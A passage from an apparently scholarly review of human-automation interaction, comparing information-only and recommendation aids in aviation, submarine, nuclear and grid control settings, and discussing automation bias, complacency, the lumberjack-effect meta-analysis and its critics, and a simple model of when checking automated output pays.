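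People made decisions faster with correct automation than without an aid. When the aids were right 80% of the time, their errors reduced accuracy more with any of the three aids that recommended an action than with the information aid. When the aids were right only 60% of the time, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. The difference between information and recommendations thus appeared when the aids were more reliable and people had more reason to follow them.

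A more accurate aid makes fewer errors, but each error may do more damage because operators trust the aid more. Suppose, in the invented case, that pilots trusted a 90% accurate command display so much that they stalled on 90% of its wrong commands instead of 60%. The average stall rate with commands would then be 18%, slightly worse than the 17.5% with the status display. Designers therefore cannot find the break-even point by testing at one level of reliability. They would have to test people at the reliability the aid will really have. For an aid good enough to install in a control room, that means very long experiments with very few errors.

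### How a suggestion changes the operator's own thinking

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) had pilots think aloud to learn how people come to accept bad advice, which an error rate does not show. The 30 airline pilots averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each had to decide where to send a flight with bad weather ahead. A map showed routes and weather, and the software calculated the fuel and time for any route a pilot drew.

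Ten pilots had only these tools, so they had to sketch every new route themselves, one leg at a time. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and request the shortest route within them from the software. The last ten saw a route suggested by the software as soon as the case appeared on the screen, but they could still request or sketch others.

The software had a weakness, which was that it treated weather forecasts as certain. The researchers chose the third of the four cases to expose this. There, the software suggested a route between two severe thunderstorms that could easily grow together. A route further west was better. The pilots chose as follows:

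| Choice | Sketching only | Suggestion on request | Automatic suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1: took the software's route, which was reasonable | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Case 2: took a slower southern route | 4 of 10 | At most 1 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Case 3: took the software's poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Case 4: took the northern route that the software favoured | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

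Suggestions clearly helped in the second case. The storm looked smaller to the south, but the aircraft would have met headwinds there. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map. The southern routes pilots chose took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. The software accounted for wind, so pilots who accepted its suggestion avoided the mistake whether or not they had thought about wind.

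The first case shows that, in exchange, pilots may look less closely at the route. Pilots sketching a route around the storm had to choose the next leg at a particular waypoint, and usually zoomed in to do so. The enlarged map showed how close the shorter leg came to the forecast storm. Several pilots then wondered aloud what would happen if the forecast were wrong, and six of the ten chose a route that stayed further away. Of the 20 pilots who could get a suggestion, 18 looked at the finished route on the national map, where it seemed fine. The suggested route was acceptable, so this did no harm, but the same habit was dangerous in the third case.

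The pilots who took the poor route in the third case had generally considered alternatives. Nine of the ten with the automatic suggestion worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of those who could request a suggestion. Several produced the better western route but rejected it only because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. They then went back to the software's route without examining it as strictly. One of them said afterwards that he preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

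Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation for this. The word describes the result, that pilots followed bad advice, but a designer needs to know why they followed it. In this case, pilots found a fault with the alternative and were left with the suggestion. Asking them to apply the same tests to both routes might have helped more than telling them to consider alternatives, which they had already done.

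Some pilots who sketched their own routes also chose poor ones. One built the poor eastern route without any suggestion, by choosing the best-looking next waypoint each time and never comparing whole routes. Another went all the way around the storm to the east and used 24% more fuel than necessary.

The numbers in the third case are also small, and a difference between one pilot in ten and four in ten could easily be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.30). The evidence about how the pilots reasoned is stronger than the evidence about how many more of them a suggestion would mislead.

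The researchers later repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*). *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith et al., 1997) concludes from both groups that a suggestion presented early in a person's own evaluation affects how they assess the situation as well as which solution they choose. This is a problem for the usual safety argument that a person will make the final decision, because the software may already have influenced the judgement that person would use to check it.

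The same could happen to grid operators who work as the recognition-primed model describes, because an automatic suggestion can arrive before they have recognised the situation themselves.

### Workload, awareness and noticing failures

Tatasciore and colleagues measured a wider range of effects in two experiments on submarine track management, the task of following the ships and other vessels (called contacts) around a submarine. As in control room work, the operator must divide attention among several jobs, and the software helps with only some of them.

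In the first experiment, *The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation*, published online in 2019, undergraduates worked with no automation, automation that gathered and analysed information, or automation that recommended decisions. Late in the session, the automation either disappeared or began giving incorrect advice.

Compared with no automation, the information aid improved performance moderately but reduced situation awareness. Recommendations improved performance more and lowered workload, and they did not reduce situation awareness any more than the information aid did. Both aids made participants worse at tasks the software did not help with. Participants given recommendations managed to take over both when they knew the aid was gone and when it began to give wrong advice. These results do not fit the view that information keeps operators alert while recommendations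 make them passive.

One possible reason that information reduces awareness is that people stop looking at the raw data once software has summarised it. They would then do worse on situation awareness questions about details that the summary left out. An integrated forecast for Line A could have the same effect if operators stopped checking the flows on the lines around it. If so, the integrated forecast is already a form of automation that reduces awareness, and a comparison that treats it as a neutral starting point will underestimate that loss.

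The second experiment, reported in *Should We Just Let the Machines Do It?* (2022), tested a higher degree of automation. Participants had to classify contacts, mark the point at which each would come closest to the submarine, and dive when necessary. They worked without automation, with software that recommended classifications, or with software that classified the contacts itself. Late in the task, the software made classification errors.

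Recommendations again improved performance on the automated job and lowered workload, but people again did worse on the other jobs. With automatic classification, situation awareness, return-to-manual performance and performance on the other jobs were no worse than with no automation. This is probably because people have to read a recommendation, decide whether to agree and respond, which takes attention from everything else, whereas software that acts by itself doesn't require them to do anything.

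When the automation classified contacts without asking for input, participants were less likely to detect the failure than those given recommendations. Just after the failure, they also classified contacts less accurately than people who had worked without automation throughout. A recommendation at least puts each decision in front of the operator. But this experiment had no information-only group, so it cannot show how recommendations compare with information for detecting errors.

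Which form is better therefore depends on what the designer wants to optimise. Recommendations have the clearest advantage in routine accuracy and workload. The evidence on awareness is mixed, and in the one direct comparison here information had no advantage. Information does best when the aid is wrong, as it did with aircraft identification, icing and targeting, although students in the first submarine experiment coped with wrong recommendations too. In a control room, the attention that recommendations take from other jobs may matter as much as any of these, because an operator who handles Line A perfectly could miss a call about a fire at a substation.

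### Did the experiments compare form or the amount of help?

To isolate the effect of presentation, an experiment would have to give every group the same findings and change only how the software presents them. This is difficult because a recommendation nearly always contains something that the information alone does not.

In the flight-planning experiment, pilots who could get suggestions had everything the sketching pilots had, plus a program that searched a huge number of routes. They avoided the headwinds in the second case because of that search, and might have done as well if the program had shown them the extra fuel needed to go south without recommending a route. The comparison between suggestions on request and automatic suggestions is easier to interpret, because both groups had the same search program and differed mainly in when its answer appeared. Their final choices were similar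 in all four cases. With ten pilots in each group, this result cannot rule out an effect of timing, but it suggests that having the answer mattered more than when it appeared.

In the icing experiment, as Bragg and colleagues describe it, one group received the location of the ice and the other received the response. Whether these messages differed in content or only in form depends on the pilot. A pilot who knows both recoveries by heart can infer "pull back and retract the flaps" from "tailplane ice", and the reverse. For a pilot who has forgotten how to handle tailplane ice, only the command supplies the procedure. Commands therefore helped more than the location did mainly in unfamiliar conditions, where pilots were also least able to notice that a command was wrong.

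Crocoll and Coury's design comes closest to separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of missing information, because one group received both status information and a recommendation. If wrong recommendations did harm only because people lacked the underlying information, this group should have been protected. Yet the group that received only status information still suffered least. This suggests that the recommendation itself is a source of harm, and it counts against simply adding more information beside the recommendation as a remedy.

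The participants and error rates in these experiments limit how far the results apply to plant and grid operators. The icing and flight-planning experiments used professionals, but in groups of only nine or ten, and the equipment was new to them. The icing and targeting aids were wrong in 20% to 40% of cases, so participants saw many errors in a short time and could learn to distrust the aid, unlike an operator whose software has been right for two years.

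## Do the costs of failure grow as the machine does more of the deciding?

Experiments with nine or ten pilots in each group are too small to settle whether recommendations leave people worse off than information does when an aid fails, so researchers have looked for a pattern across many experiments. They expected a pattern nicknamed the "lumberjack effect". *The higher the tree, the harder it falls* (Wickens, 2021) compares automation that is correct to a standing tree and automation that fails to a falling one. On this view, a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers workload, but when the automation fails, performance drops further because operators have lost situation awareness.

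Wickens and colleagues base this claim on a 2014 meta-analysis that three of them published with Huiyang Li. It statistically pools the results of 18 earlier experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, including the ones on aircraft identification, icing and targeting.

### Pooling 18 experiments

Within each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation, with unaided work at the bottom, and again by result, such as how well people performed. They then used Kendall's tau (τ) to measure how closely the two rankings agreed.

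To find tau, take every possible pair of conditions and check whether the one with more automation also had the higher result. If *C* is the number of pairs where it did and *D* the number where it had the lower result, then without ties

τ = (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*)

An experiment with no aid, a status display and a command display has three pairs of conditions to compare. If performance improves at each step, all three pairs agree and τ is +1; if it worsens at each step, τ is −1. If two pairs agree and one disagrees, τ is (2 − 1) / 3, or +.33. If performance is equally good with both displays and better than with no aid, two pairs agree and one is tied, so τ, corrected for the tie, is 2 / √(3 × 2), or +.82.

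The meta-analysis gave these averages:

| Result | Experiments with data | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +.51 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.29 |
| Rated workload | 12 | −.24 |

More automation thus usually went with better routine performance and, somewhat less consistently, with worse performance after the aid was gone. The figures measure how consistently results rose or fell as automation increased, so −.34 does not mean a 34% drop in performance.

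The benefit in routine operation is well supported (*p* < .001). The evidence for declines in return-to-manual performance (*p* = .03) and situation awareness (*p* = .049) is weaker. Both of these values come from one-tailed tests, which count only evidence in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would roughly double them to .06 and .10, above the usual .05 threshold. The drop in workload was not significant even on a one-tailed test, and in two experiments workload rose strongly with automation.

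The situation awareness figure also combines different measures. In some experiments, operators answered questions, as in SAGAT. For others, the researchers treated omission and commission errors as signs of lost awareness, but an operator can follow wrong advice for other reasons, such as believing that the software has better data.

### Is there a boundary at action selection?

The meta-analysis's most important claim for the choice between information and recommendations is that the costs of failure rise sharply between information analysis and action selection. In the six of its 18 experiments that compared automation on both sides of that boundary, the average τ was +.68 for routine performance and −.90 for return-to-manual performance, which is much stronger than the −.34 for all experiments.

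The researchers suggest that choosing actions keeps operators aware of the situation. They draw on the "generation effect" from memory research, in which people remember words better when they produce them than when they only read them. By this reasoning, an operator who has spent the afternoon working out how to relieve Line A would be better prepared when the software stops than one who has spent it pressing "accept". The researchers therefore advise designers who worry about return-to-manual performance to keep operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions.

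However, the −.90 comes from only two experiments. The other four that crossed the boundary have no return-to-manual result in the table. The two values are −.82 and −1.00, and two authors of the meta-analysis worked on both experiments. Without this pair, the average for the remaining seven experiments with return-to-manual data would be about −.17. (The routine figure has a smaller problem, since the six values in the table average +.74, not +.68.)

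The experiments with icing, aircraft identification and targeting are among the six, but they contribute nothing to the −.90 because they tested aids that were sometimes wrong. The meta-analysis defined return-to-manual performance as performance after a complete breakdown. Wrong recommendations did more harm than wrong information in the three experiments, which is evidence about over-reliance but does not show that people who receive recommendations lose the ability to work without them. An operator could have one problem without the other. For example, pilots who know both icing recoveries by heart may still obey a wrong command.

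The researchers also found the boundary after the experiments were done, by going through several features that might explain why some experiments had a stronger trade-off. These included practice time, participants' experience, the number of tasks and the design of the display, but the boundary stood out. Someone who tries enough features will sometimes find one that fits by chance, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new set of experiments. Later laboratory work does not clearly confirm it. In the first submarine experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, for example, students who had received recommendations took over successfully when they knew the aid was gone.

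Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis could rank conditions only by whether they differed significantly. A significant difference of two seconds counts as much as one of two minutes, and a large difference may count as a tie if the experiment had too few participants for it to reach significance. A designer therefore cannot use the ranking to judge whether the harm from failure outweighs the routine benefit.

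Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students. The meta-analysis found no sign that experts differed from students, but it had very little data to test this. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a 2018 critique, Jamieson and Skraaning picked out the four experiments with other participants. Two used military personnel on tasks outside or only partly within their expertise, one used air traffic controllers, and the icing experiment used airline pilots. Only the controllers' experiment measured return-to-manual performance, and its τ was zero. More automation improved routine performance only in the icing experiment, and none of the three that measured situation awareness found an effect on it.

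Those zeros are also weak evidence, because one of the military experiments had six participants and the other had three in each condition, so a real effect could easily have gone undetected. Hardly anyone had tested whether professionals escape the trade-off, and the four experiments do not show that they do.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports an experiment with licensed nuclear operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. The experiment dates from 2002, and its designers had not planned it as a test of the lumberjack effect.

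Eight crews used a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through a written procedure. Each crew worked at four levels of automation, from doing every step by hand to leaving much of the procedure to the software.

Skraaning and Jamieson describe the scenario, which had three phases, in a 2024 reply to their critics. For the first half hour, the crew tested the plant's pressure relief system. They opened and closed 16 pilot valves, small valves that control the larger relief valves, and checked that each relief valve had closed. One relief valve stayed open, so the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step and the procedure software could not continue. The crew was supposed to shut off that valve's line by closing a block valve.

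A disturbance, such as a steam leak or the loss of a cooling pump, then made the relief system operate. A relief valve stuck open could make the plant cool too fast and lose coolant, so the crew had to close the block valve quickly. Finally, the reactor shut down automatically, the relief system operated again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more. The experimenters prepared four variants, with different valves and disturbances, and randomly assigned them to the four degrees of automation.

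If the lumberjack effect held here, crews with more automation should have been slower or less accurate. But response time, task performance and workload did not differ significantly between the four versions. Contrary to the prediction, situation awareness rose steadily with automation, and this trend accounted for 30% of the variation in the scores (*p* = .01).

Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, discusses this experiment alongside other simulator work. In an earlier experiment at the French utility EDF, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on performance during failures, situation awareness or workload. This fits an optimistic view in which automation improves routine work without making operators worse at handling failures. But the published statistics imply only six participants. They worked alone and did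 not have to use the procedure system, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators.

In another study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers used performance scores, video and interviews to look for moments when crews had lost track of the plant. They found 17 probable cases and had plant experts examine them, but concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred.

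Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether a real plant has a single degree of automation that can be ranked. Experts had classified six scenarios from a 1998 experiment as having high or low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce these labels from records of what the automatic devices did. They counted automatic actions, subtracted manual ones, added up how long each device was active, and tried various combinations of these measures. They could not match the experts' labels, and changing the formula could produce almost any classification. This is a problem for comparing whole plants or control rooms. It is less of a problem for comparing a forecast with a recommendation for the same overload, because one aid clearly includes a stage that the other lacks.

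### Did the crew study test the right thing?

Wickens and colleagues replied that the crew study was not a proper test and gave five reasons. The most serious is that only a plant valve failed, whereas a proper test would need the procedure system itself to fail.

Skraaning and Jamieson consider this definition of failure too narrow. The software stopped at a step it could not carry out, so the crew lost its help even though nothing in it had broken. They cite van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), who point out in *Framing Automation and Human Error* that operators care whether the automation still does its job, whatever the cause. Even a critic who otherwise largely sided with Wickens and colleagues accepted that the stuck valve was representative of many automation failures.

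The scenario therefore tests something realistic, but it cannot show what happens when a crew loses its aid without warning or gets wrong advice from it. The first phase was designed to let the crew see the fault, so they had a chance to learn which valve was stuck before the consequences became serious. Operators are most vulnerable when a failure is unexpected. Jamieson and Skraaning were also unclear about how to classify the crews' result. Their 2018 table lists it under routine performance, but the 2020 article treats it as failure performance.

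Wickens and colleagues also object to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, from 1 to 6, and the experimenters counted how often the ratings agreed with those of experts. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Someone with good general knowledge of the plant could also score well without following events.

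Skraaning and Jamieson reply that no measure of situation awareness is well validated for process control. They explain that their own measure grew out of an eye-tracking method that recorded whether operators looked at the important displays. In two studies, scores from that method correlated with scores from a questionnaire given while the simulation was frozen (|*r*| of about .5). This supports the eye-tracking method but gives much weaker support to the ratings that replaced it. They also fairly point out that the meta-analysis was not strict about measures either, since it counted errors as lost awareness.

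The same crews used all four versions, so general knowledge cannot easily explain why scores rose with automation. But the more automated versions may have shown operators which measurements mattered by working through the steps for them. Operators would then give better ratings without knowing more about the current state of the plant. So the finding is good evidence against a large loss of this sort of knowledge, but weak evidence that automation improved awareness in Endsley's sense.

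A third objection is that the study had only eight crews, so it could have missed a fairly large effect, and its non-significant result does not show that there was none. In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning conceded that the study may have had too little statistical power. They added data from two more scenarios in the same series, which raised the power to .94, meaning a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. The results were still far from significant (*p* = .78 for response time and *p* = .70 for task performance).

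This is their best answer to any of the five objections. It makes a large effect on handling plant faults unlikely but doesn't exclude a small one. Whether a delay of a few seconds matters in a nuclear plant depends on the fault, so an estimate of the difference in seconds, with its margin of error, would be more useful than another *p* value.

Critics in 2024 added that crews met a stuck valve in every scenario and would soon expect it. Skraaning and Jamieson answer that the crews did not settle on one solution. Some discovered the block valve, some tried less effective methods, and some never solved the problem. Skraaning and Jamieson also presented the scenarios in random order so that practice would not systematically favour one version. But practice still adds variation, which makes a real difference harder to detect with few crews.

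Fourth, the study did not measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off, so a full test needs to show both how much automation helps performance in normal operation and how much it hurts performance when it fails. The objection is correct but limited, because if more automation clearly made failures worse, that would be visible without a routine measure. But the study cannot establish whether the procedure system was useful enough for crews to come to depend on it. If it helped them little, losing it would have had little effect on their performance.

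The fifth objection is that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the operators' own opinions. As the degree of automation rose, operators reported poorer cooperation with it and more out-of-the-loop difficulty. The degree of automation accounted for 41% of the variation in the cooperation ratings, the largest effect in the experiment, and 20% of the variation in the out-of-the-loop ratings. Jamieson and Skraaning respond that operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system, and that the lumberjack effect concerns performance, not how people feel about working with automation.

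They are right that the ratings cannot replace a performance measure, but they apply a different standard to the awareness scores, which are also based on ratings operators made after the scenario. The complaints also deserve attention because experienced operators may notice that they are following events less closely even before this affects a measurable outcome. One could test this by removing the procedure system without warning and seeing whether the operators who complained most also had the most trouble.

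Neither side has enough evidence to settle the question for trained crews. The meta-analysis shows that more automation usually improves routine performance in laboratory tasks, and it gives moderate evidence that people then do worse when the automation disappears. It does not establish that performance drops steeply when automation goes from providing information to making recommendations. Jamieson and Skraaning found that more automated procedures did not noticeably harm how licensed crews handled a stuck valve, so designers cannot assume the laboratory pattern will appear in every control room. But they have not shown that such crews would cope if the procedures themselves were wrong or unavailable. Wickens and colleagues conclude that the question remains open for complex work settings, which is more cautious than the 2014 conclusions.

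### What counts as an automation failure?

The dispute over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to propose a classification of failures in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They had noticed that experimenters mostly use one kind, in which an automatic function stops working for no apparent reason. Real accidents are often more complicated. The classification has three groups of automation failures and a further group for human and organisational mistakes:

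| Group | What goes wrong | Example from aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary automation failure | One function stops or malfunctions, for instance through loss of power or a programming error | Ice on the instruments deprives the crew of a reliable airspeed reading (Midwest Express 490) |
| Systemic automation failure | Connected parts produce a bad result together, for instance when a sensor feeds false data to working software | Automation keeps compensating for a failed component and so hides it (Air Transat 236) |
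| Human-automation interaction breakdown | The design does not suit the people using it, for instance through hidden modes or misleading advice | The automation enters a mode that the pilots do not expect (Asiana 214) |
| Human or organisational slip or misconception | Someone uses the automation wrongly, for instance because of poor training or a confusing control | A pilot switches the automation off by accident (Eastern 401) |

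The invented case of Line C belongs mainly in the systemic group, because the contingency analysis works as its programmers intended but receives a false report that the line is in service.

The form of output matters in this kind of failure because a recommendation can hide the data that contradict it, such as the zero on Line C's flow meter. An information-only display can also hide such data if it replaces the flows with a single forecast. Experimenters test return-to-manual performance by switching off the aid, so these tests cannot reveal either effect.

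A review of 164 vehicle automation studies, which Skraaning and Jamieson discuss in their 2024 reply, suggests that researchers rarely test systemic failures. The reviewers applied the classification to 93 failure events. About 88% of the studies involved automation entering an unexpected or hidden mode, and only two used a systemic failure. This supports the complaint that experiments lack variety but contradicts the claim that experimenters nearly always use a sudden, unexplained loss of function.

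Several of the 15 published commentaries pointed out that the groups overlap. For example, software might give misleading advice because of a programming error, which would be an elementary failure, or because its designers never showed its limits, which would be a breakdown in interaction. Skraaning and Jamieson separate the two by what went wrong in the machine, but an operator might see the same bad recommendation in both cases. Another commentator objected that nobody has shown that people respond differently to the different groups, and Skraaning and Jamieson accept this. For now, the classification lists failures worth testing but does not predict which would be hardest to handle.

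Commentators largely agreed that the failures in most experiments are unrepresentative. Participants typically see a fixed number of errors in random order, with no cause they could learn to recognise. An experienced operator often knows when to be suspicious of a tool, for example after a crew has worked on a line and may have left its status wrong in the model. Random errors give operators no chance to use such knowledge, so the experiments might make trained people look more vulnerable than they are. However, frequent errors may also keep participants unusually alert.

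New experiments in Halden, Norway, are meant to supply some of the missing evidence. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a compact laboratory where operators use a simulator of a small modular reactor and deal with systemic failures, such as automatic systems that work against each other or automation that keeps operating outside its limits. The researchers want to learn whether such failures impair performance and then test ways to help. IFE (2024), the institute that runs the laboratory, scheduled a presentation of the second experiment for a meeting in May 2025.

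Operators in this laboratory work alone, which lets the researchers collect more independent results than they could from eight full crews. But it removes a safeguard of real control rooms, where a second operator may notice a contradiction the first missed. The experiments also rely on the simulator's built-in automation, so they are unlikely to compare a forecast with a recommendation based on the same false data.

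## Why does checking decline, and how do reliability and alerts affect it?

An operator can discover that a forecast or recommendation is wrong only by comparing it with another source, such as the flow meter on Line C. People who work with automation make such comparisons less often than they could. Researchers have proposed several reasons for this. The reasons call for different remedies, so a designer needs to know which one applies. For example, a rest break may help a tired operator but does nothing for one who is busy with another job.

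### Attention goes to other tasks

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Over four half-hour sessions, 40 people steered by hand and managed the fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to catch the malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's detection rate stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others.

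After about 20 minutes, people using a routine with constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people using one whose reliability varied. But when participants only had to monitor the systems, they caught failures very efficiently with either kind of routine.

The result for monitoring alone is the best evidence about the cause, because people would have missed failures then too if monitoring itself had worn them out. Instead, they seem to have shifted their attention to the tasks that were not automated. This is often reasonable, since an operator with a field crew on the phone and two alarms on the screen has to neglect something, and a program that has behaved the same way all afternoon is a natural choice. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, among other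 work, for the view that complacency grows as the operator's load rises.

### The output takes the place of the evidence

Competing tasks cannot fully explain why checking declines. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a moving target centred with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched gauges for values in a red zone. Half the students also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

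Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%). Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six.

The aided students apparently missed events because they looked at the gauges less. General tiredness cannot explain the misses, because the unaided students did the same tasks for just as long. There is also no sign that the aided students shifted their attention to something else, since they were no better with the joystick and rated the work as equally difficult.

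Cases where the aid gave wrong instructions are harder to interpret. Skitka distinguishes people who never look at the gauge from people who look at it but give it less weight than the aid. A more prominent gauge would help the first group but probably not the second.

Philosophers and psychologists also disagree about why people defer to software. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses two rival accounts, that people use the output as a mental shortcut and that they trust the machine too much. Skitka's results fit the shortcut account better, because students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but students put both figures at about 82%.

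Students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions missed fewer events (*r* = −.35) and followed fewer wrong instructions (*r* = −.44). Doubt may make people check, but students who checked more would also have discovered more of the aid's mistakes. The strongest correlation (*r* = .66) was between following wrong instructions and feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task.

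Despite these errors, aided students responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for unaided students. The aid was therefore worth having if all the events mattered equally. But the aid alone was right on 88 events, so the students added almost nothing to it, even though they had perfect instruments.

Experienced pilots made a similar mistake in related trials that Aviation Today describes. Before a simulated flight, the researchers reminded them of five other signs of an engine fire. Nearly all the pilots then shut down an engine because of a false fire message. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire.

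In a follow-up with 144 students, Skitka had some students work in pairs, showed some the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, and told some during training that they must verify each instruction. None of these measures significantly reduced either kind of error. Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed, from 3.84 of six with ordinary training to 2.59, but they missed just as many unannounced events.

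The result for pairs is discouraging for control rooms that count on a second operator to notice what the first missed. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, and only the first could press the buttons. A colleague whose job is to cross-check might do better.

### Long watches and lost awareness

People also get worse at detecting rare signals over time, even when they are trying. This vigilance decrement has been observed in cyber intrusion detection, semi-automated train operation and industrial process control. People may also miss quite large changes in a scene they are watching, and they greatly overestimate their ability to notice them (van der Kleij, Hueting and Schraagen, 2018, *Change detection support for supervisory controllers of highly automated systems*). An operator who feels alert at four in the morning is therefore not a good judge of whether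 they would notice a new row for Line A.

Some of the decline may come from mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) links mind wandering to the difficulties of supervising automation. Mind wandering and loss of sensitivity may look the same in a record of missed signals, but they may need different treatment. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) examines the distinction using eye movements.

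The "out-of-the-loop performance problem" is the trouble an operator who has only been watching has in understanding the situation and taking over when automation fails. In an experiment where an expert system automated a navigation task, low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. The usual explanation, which resembles the generation effect, is that people process the information behind a decision less deeply when they receive the decision than when they make it themselves.

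*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with 30 people that only partly supports that explanation, which predicts that operators will know less whenever software chooses for them. Participants recovered less well from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. But their situation awareness was higher when the automation selected the option, so memory for one's own decisions cannot be the only thing that determines awareness. Perhaps leaving the choice to the software gave them more time to watch the process.

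In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls a broader version of the problem the "automation conundrum". The more reliable and robust the automation, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Some decline in checking makes sense, because checks take time. A simple model shows when. (The model and its numbers are only an illustration.) Let *p* be the system's reliability, meaning the probability that its output is right, and *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one. *L* is the loss from acting on an error, and *c* is the cost of a check in the same units, including the other work it delays. Checking pays when

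(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose *d* is 0.8, *L* is 200 and *c* is 4. If the software is right 95% of the time, a check saves 0.05 × 0.8 × 200 = 8 on average, which is twice *c*. If it is right 99% of the time, a check saves only 1.6, so it isn't worth making. The break-even reliability is 1 − *c*/(*dL*), or 97.5%.

An operator who stops checking when the software improves from 95% to 99% accuracy is therefore sensible by this standard. But the improvement then only saves the operator time and doesn't make the system safer. With the old software, 5% of outputs were wrong and checks caught four-fifths of those errors, so 1% of outputs were uncaught errors. That share is still 1% with the new software, because 1% of outputs are wrong and nobody checks them.

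The way a display presents its output changes both *c* and *d*. Suppose the software recommends moving 110 MW to relieve Line A:

| What the operator sees | Cost of a check (*c*) | Chance of finding an error (*d*) | Checking pays below |
|---|---|---|---|
| The recommendation alone, with line flows on other screens | 4 | 0.8 | 97.5% reliability |
| The recommendation with all nearby line flows beside it | 1 | 0.8 | 99.4% reliability |
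| The recommendation with a short summary that omits Line C | 1 | 0.2 | 97.5% reliability |

Putting the flows beside the recommendation makes checking worthwhile even when the software is very reliable. The short summary is as quick to read as the flows, but operators who checked against it would find only one error in five. It could do harm if operators who have read it feel they have checked and don't open the other screens. An explanation can also make checking easier if it contains something the operator can verify.

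The operator's own knowledge also affects *d*. In two experiments, with 200 and 34 participants, Zhang (2025, *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*) found that people relied on AI less appropriately when the decision was harder. People most want advice on hard decisions, but someone with no idea of the right answer has little to compare the advice with.

Real operators depart from the model for both good and bad reasons. They don't know *p* and can learn it only slowly from experience. Software that is right 97% of the time has about a 1 in 20 chance of handling 100 cases without an error. An operator who has seen 100 correct outputs in a row therefore can't rule out an accuracy of 97%, at which checking is still worthwhile.

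*p* also varies from case to case. It is lower just after a crew has worked on a line, for example, so an operator who checks only then could catch many of the errors with little effort. How much a check disrupts other work varies too. In a storm, every minute spent on Line C delays something else, but a mistake also does more harm, so it is not obvious whether a busy operator should check more or less.

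The model also leaves out a benefit of checking, which is that looking at the flows keeps the operator informed about the grid even when the recommendation is right. This knowledge is useful if the program later crashes, so operators should check somewhat more than the formula implies.

Skitka's students checked the gauges much less than one might expect, given that they thought the aid was wrong nearly a fifth of the time and the gauges were on the same screen. But they were taking part for course credit, so errors had almost no consequences for them. Experiments like this one may underestimate how much people check when real equipment is at stake.

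People also don't necessarily want to decide afresh each time. The pilots in Zhang's interviews said they would not trust an AI system blindly, but they thought that a system whose every recommendation they had to question would be more of a burden than a help. In terms of the model, they wanted software whose output either needed no checking or took very little effort to check.

### Alarms and silence

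Operators respond when an alarm sounds, and when it is silent they infer that nothing is wrong. They can't infer this from the absence of advice about what to do if they have to request that advice. If an alarm system misses real problems, operators have reason to stop relying on its silence and search for problems themselves. False alarms give them reason to respond slowly or not at all.

The automatic routine in the 1993 experiment erred by missing malfunctions. People monitored it better when its miss rate varied than when the rate was constant, whether the constant rate was low or high. Skitka's aid missed only six events in 100, and students still relied on it when it gave no alert. Operators often learn nothing from a miss because they never find out about it, whereas they discover a false alarm as soon as they investigate it.

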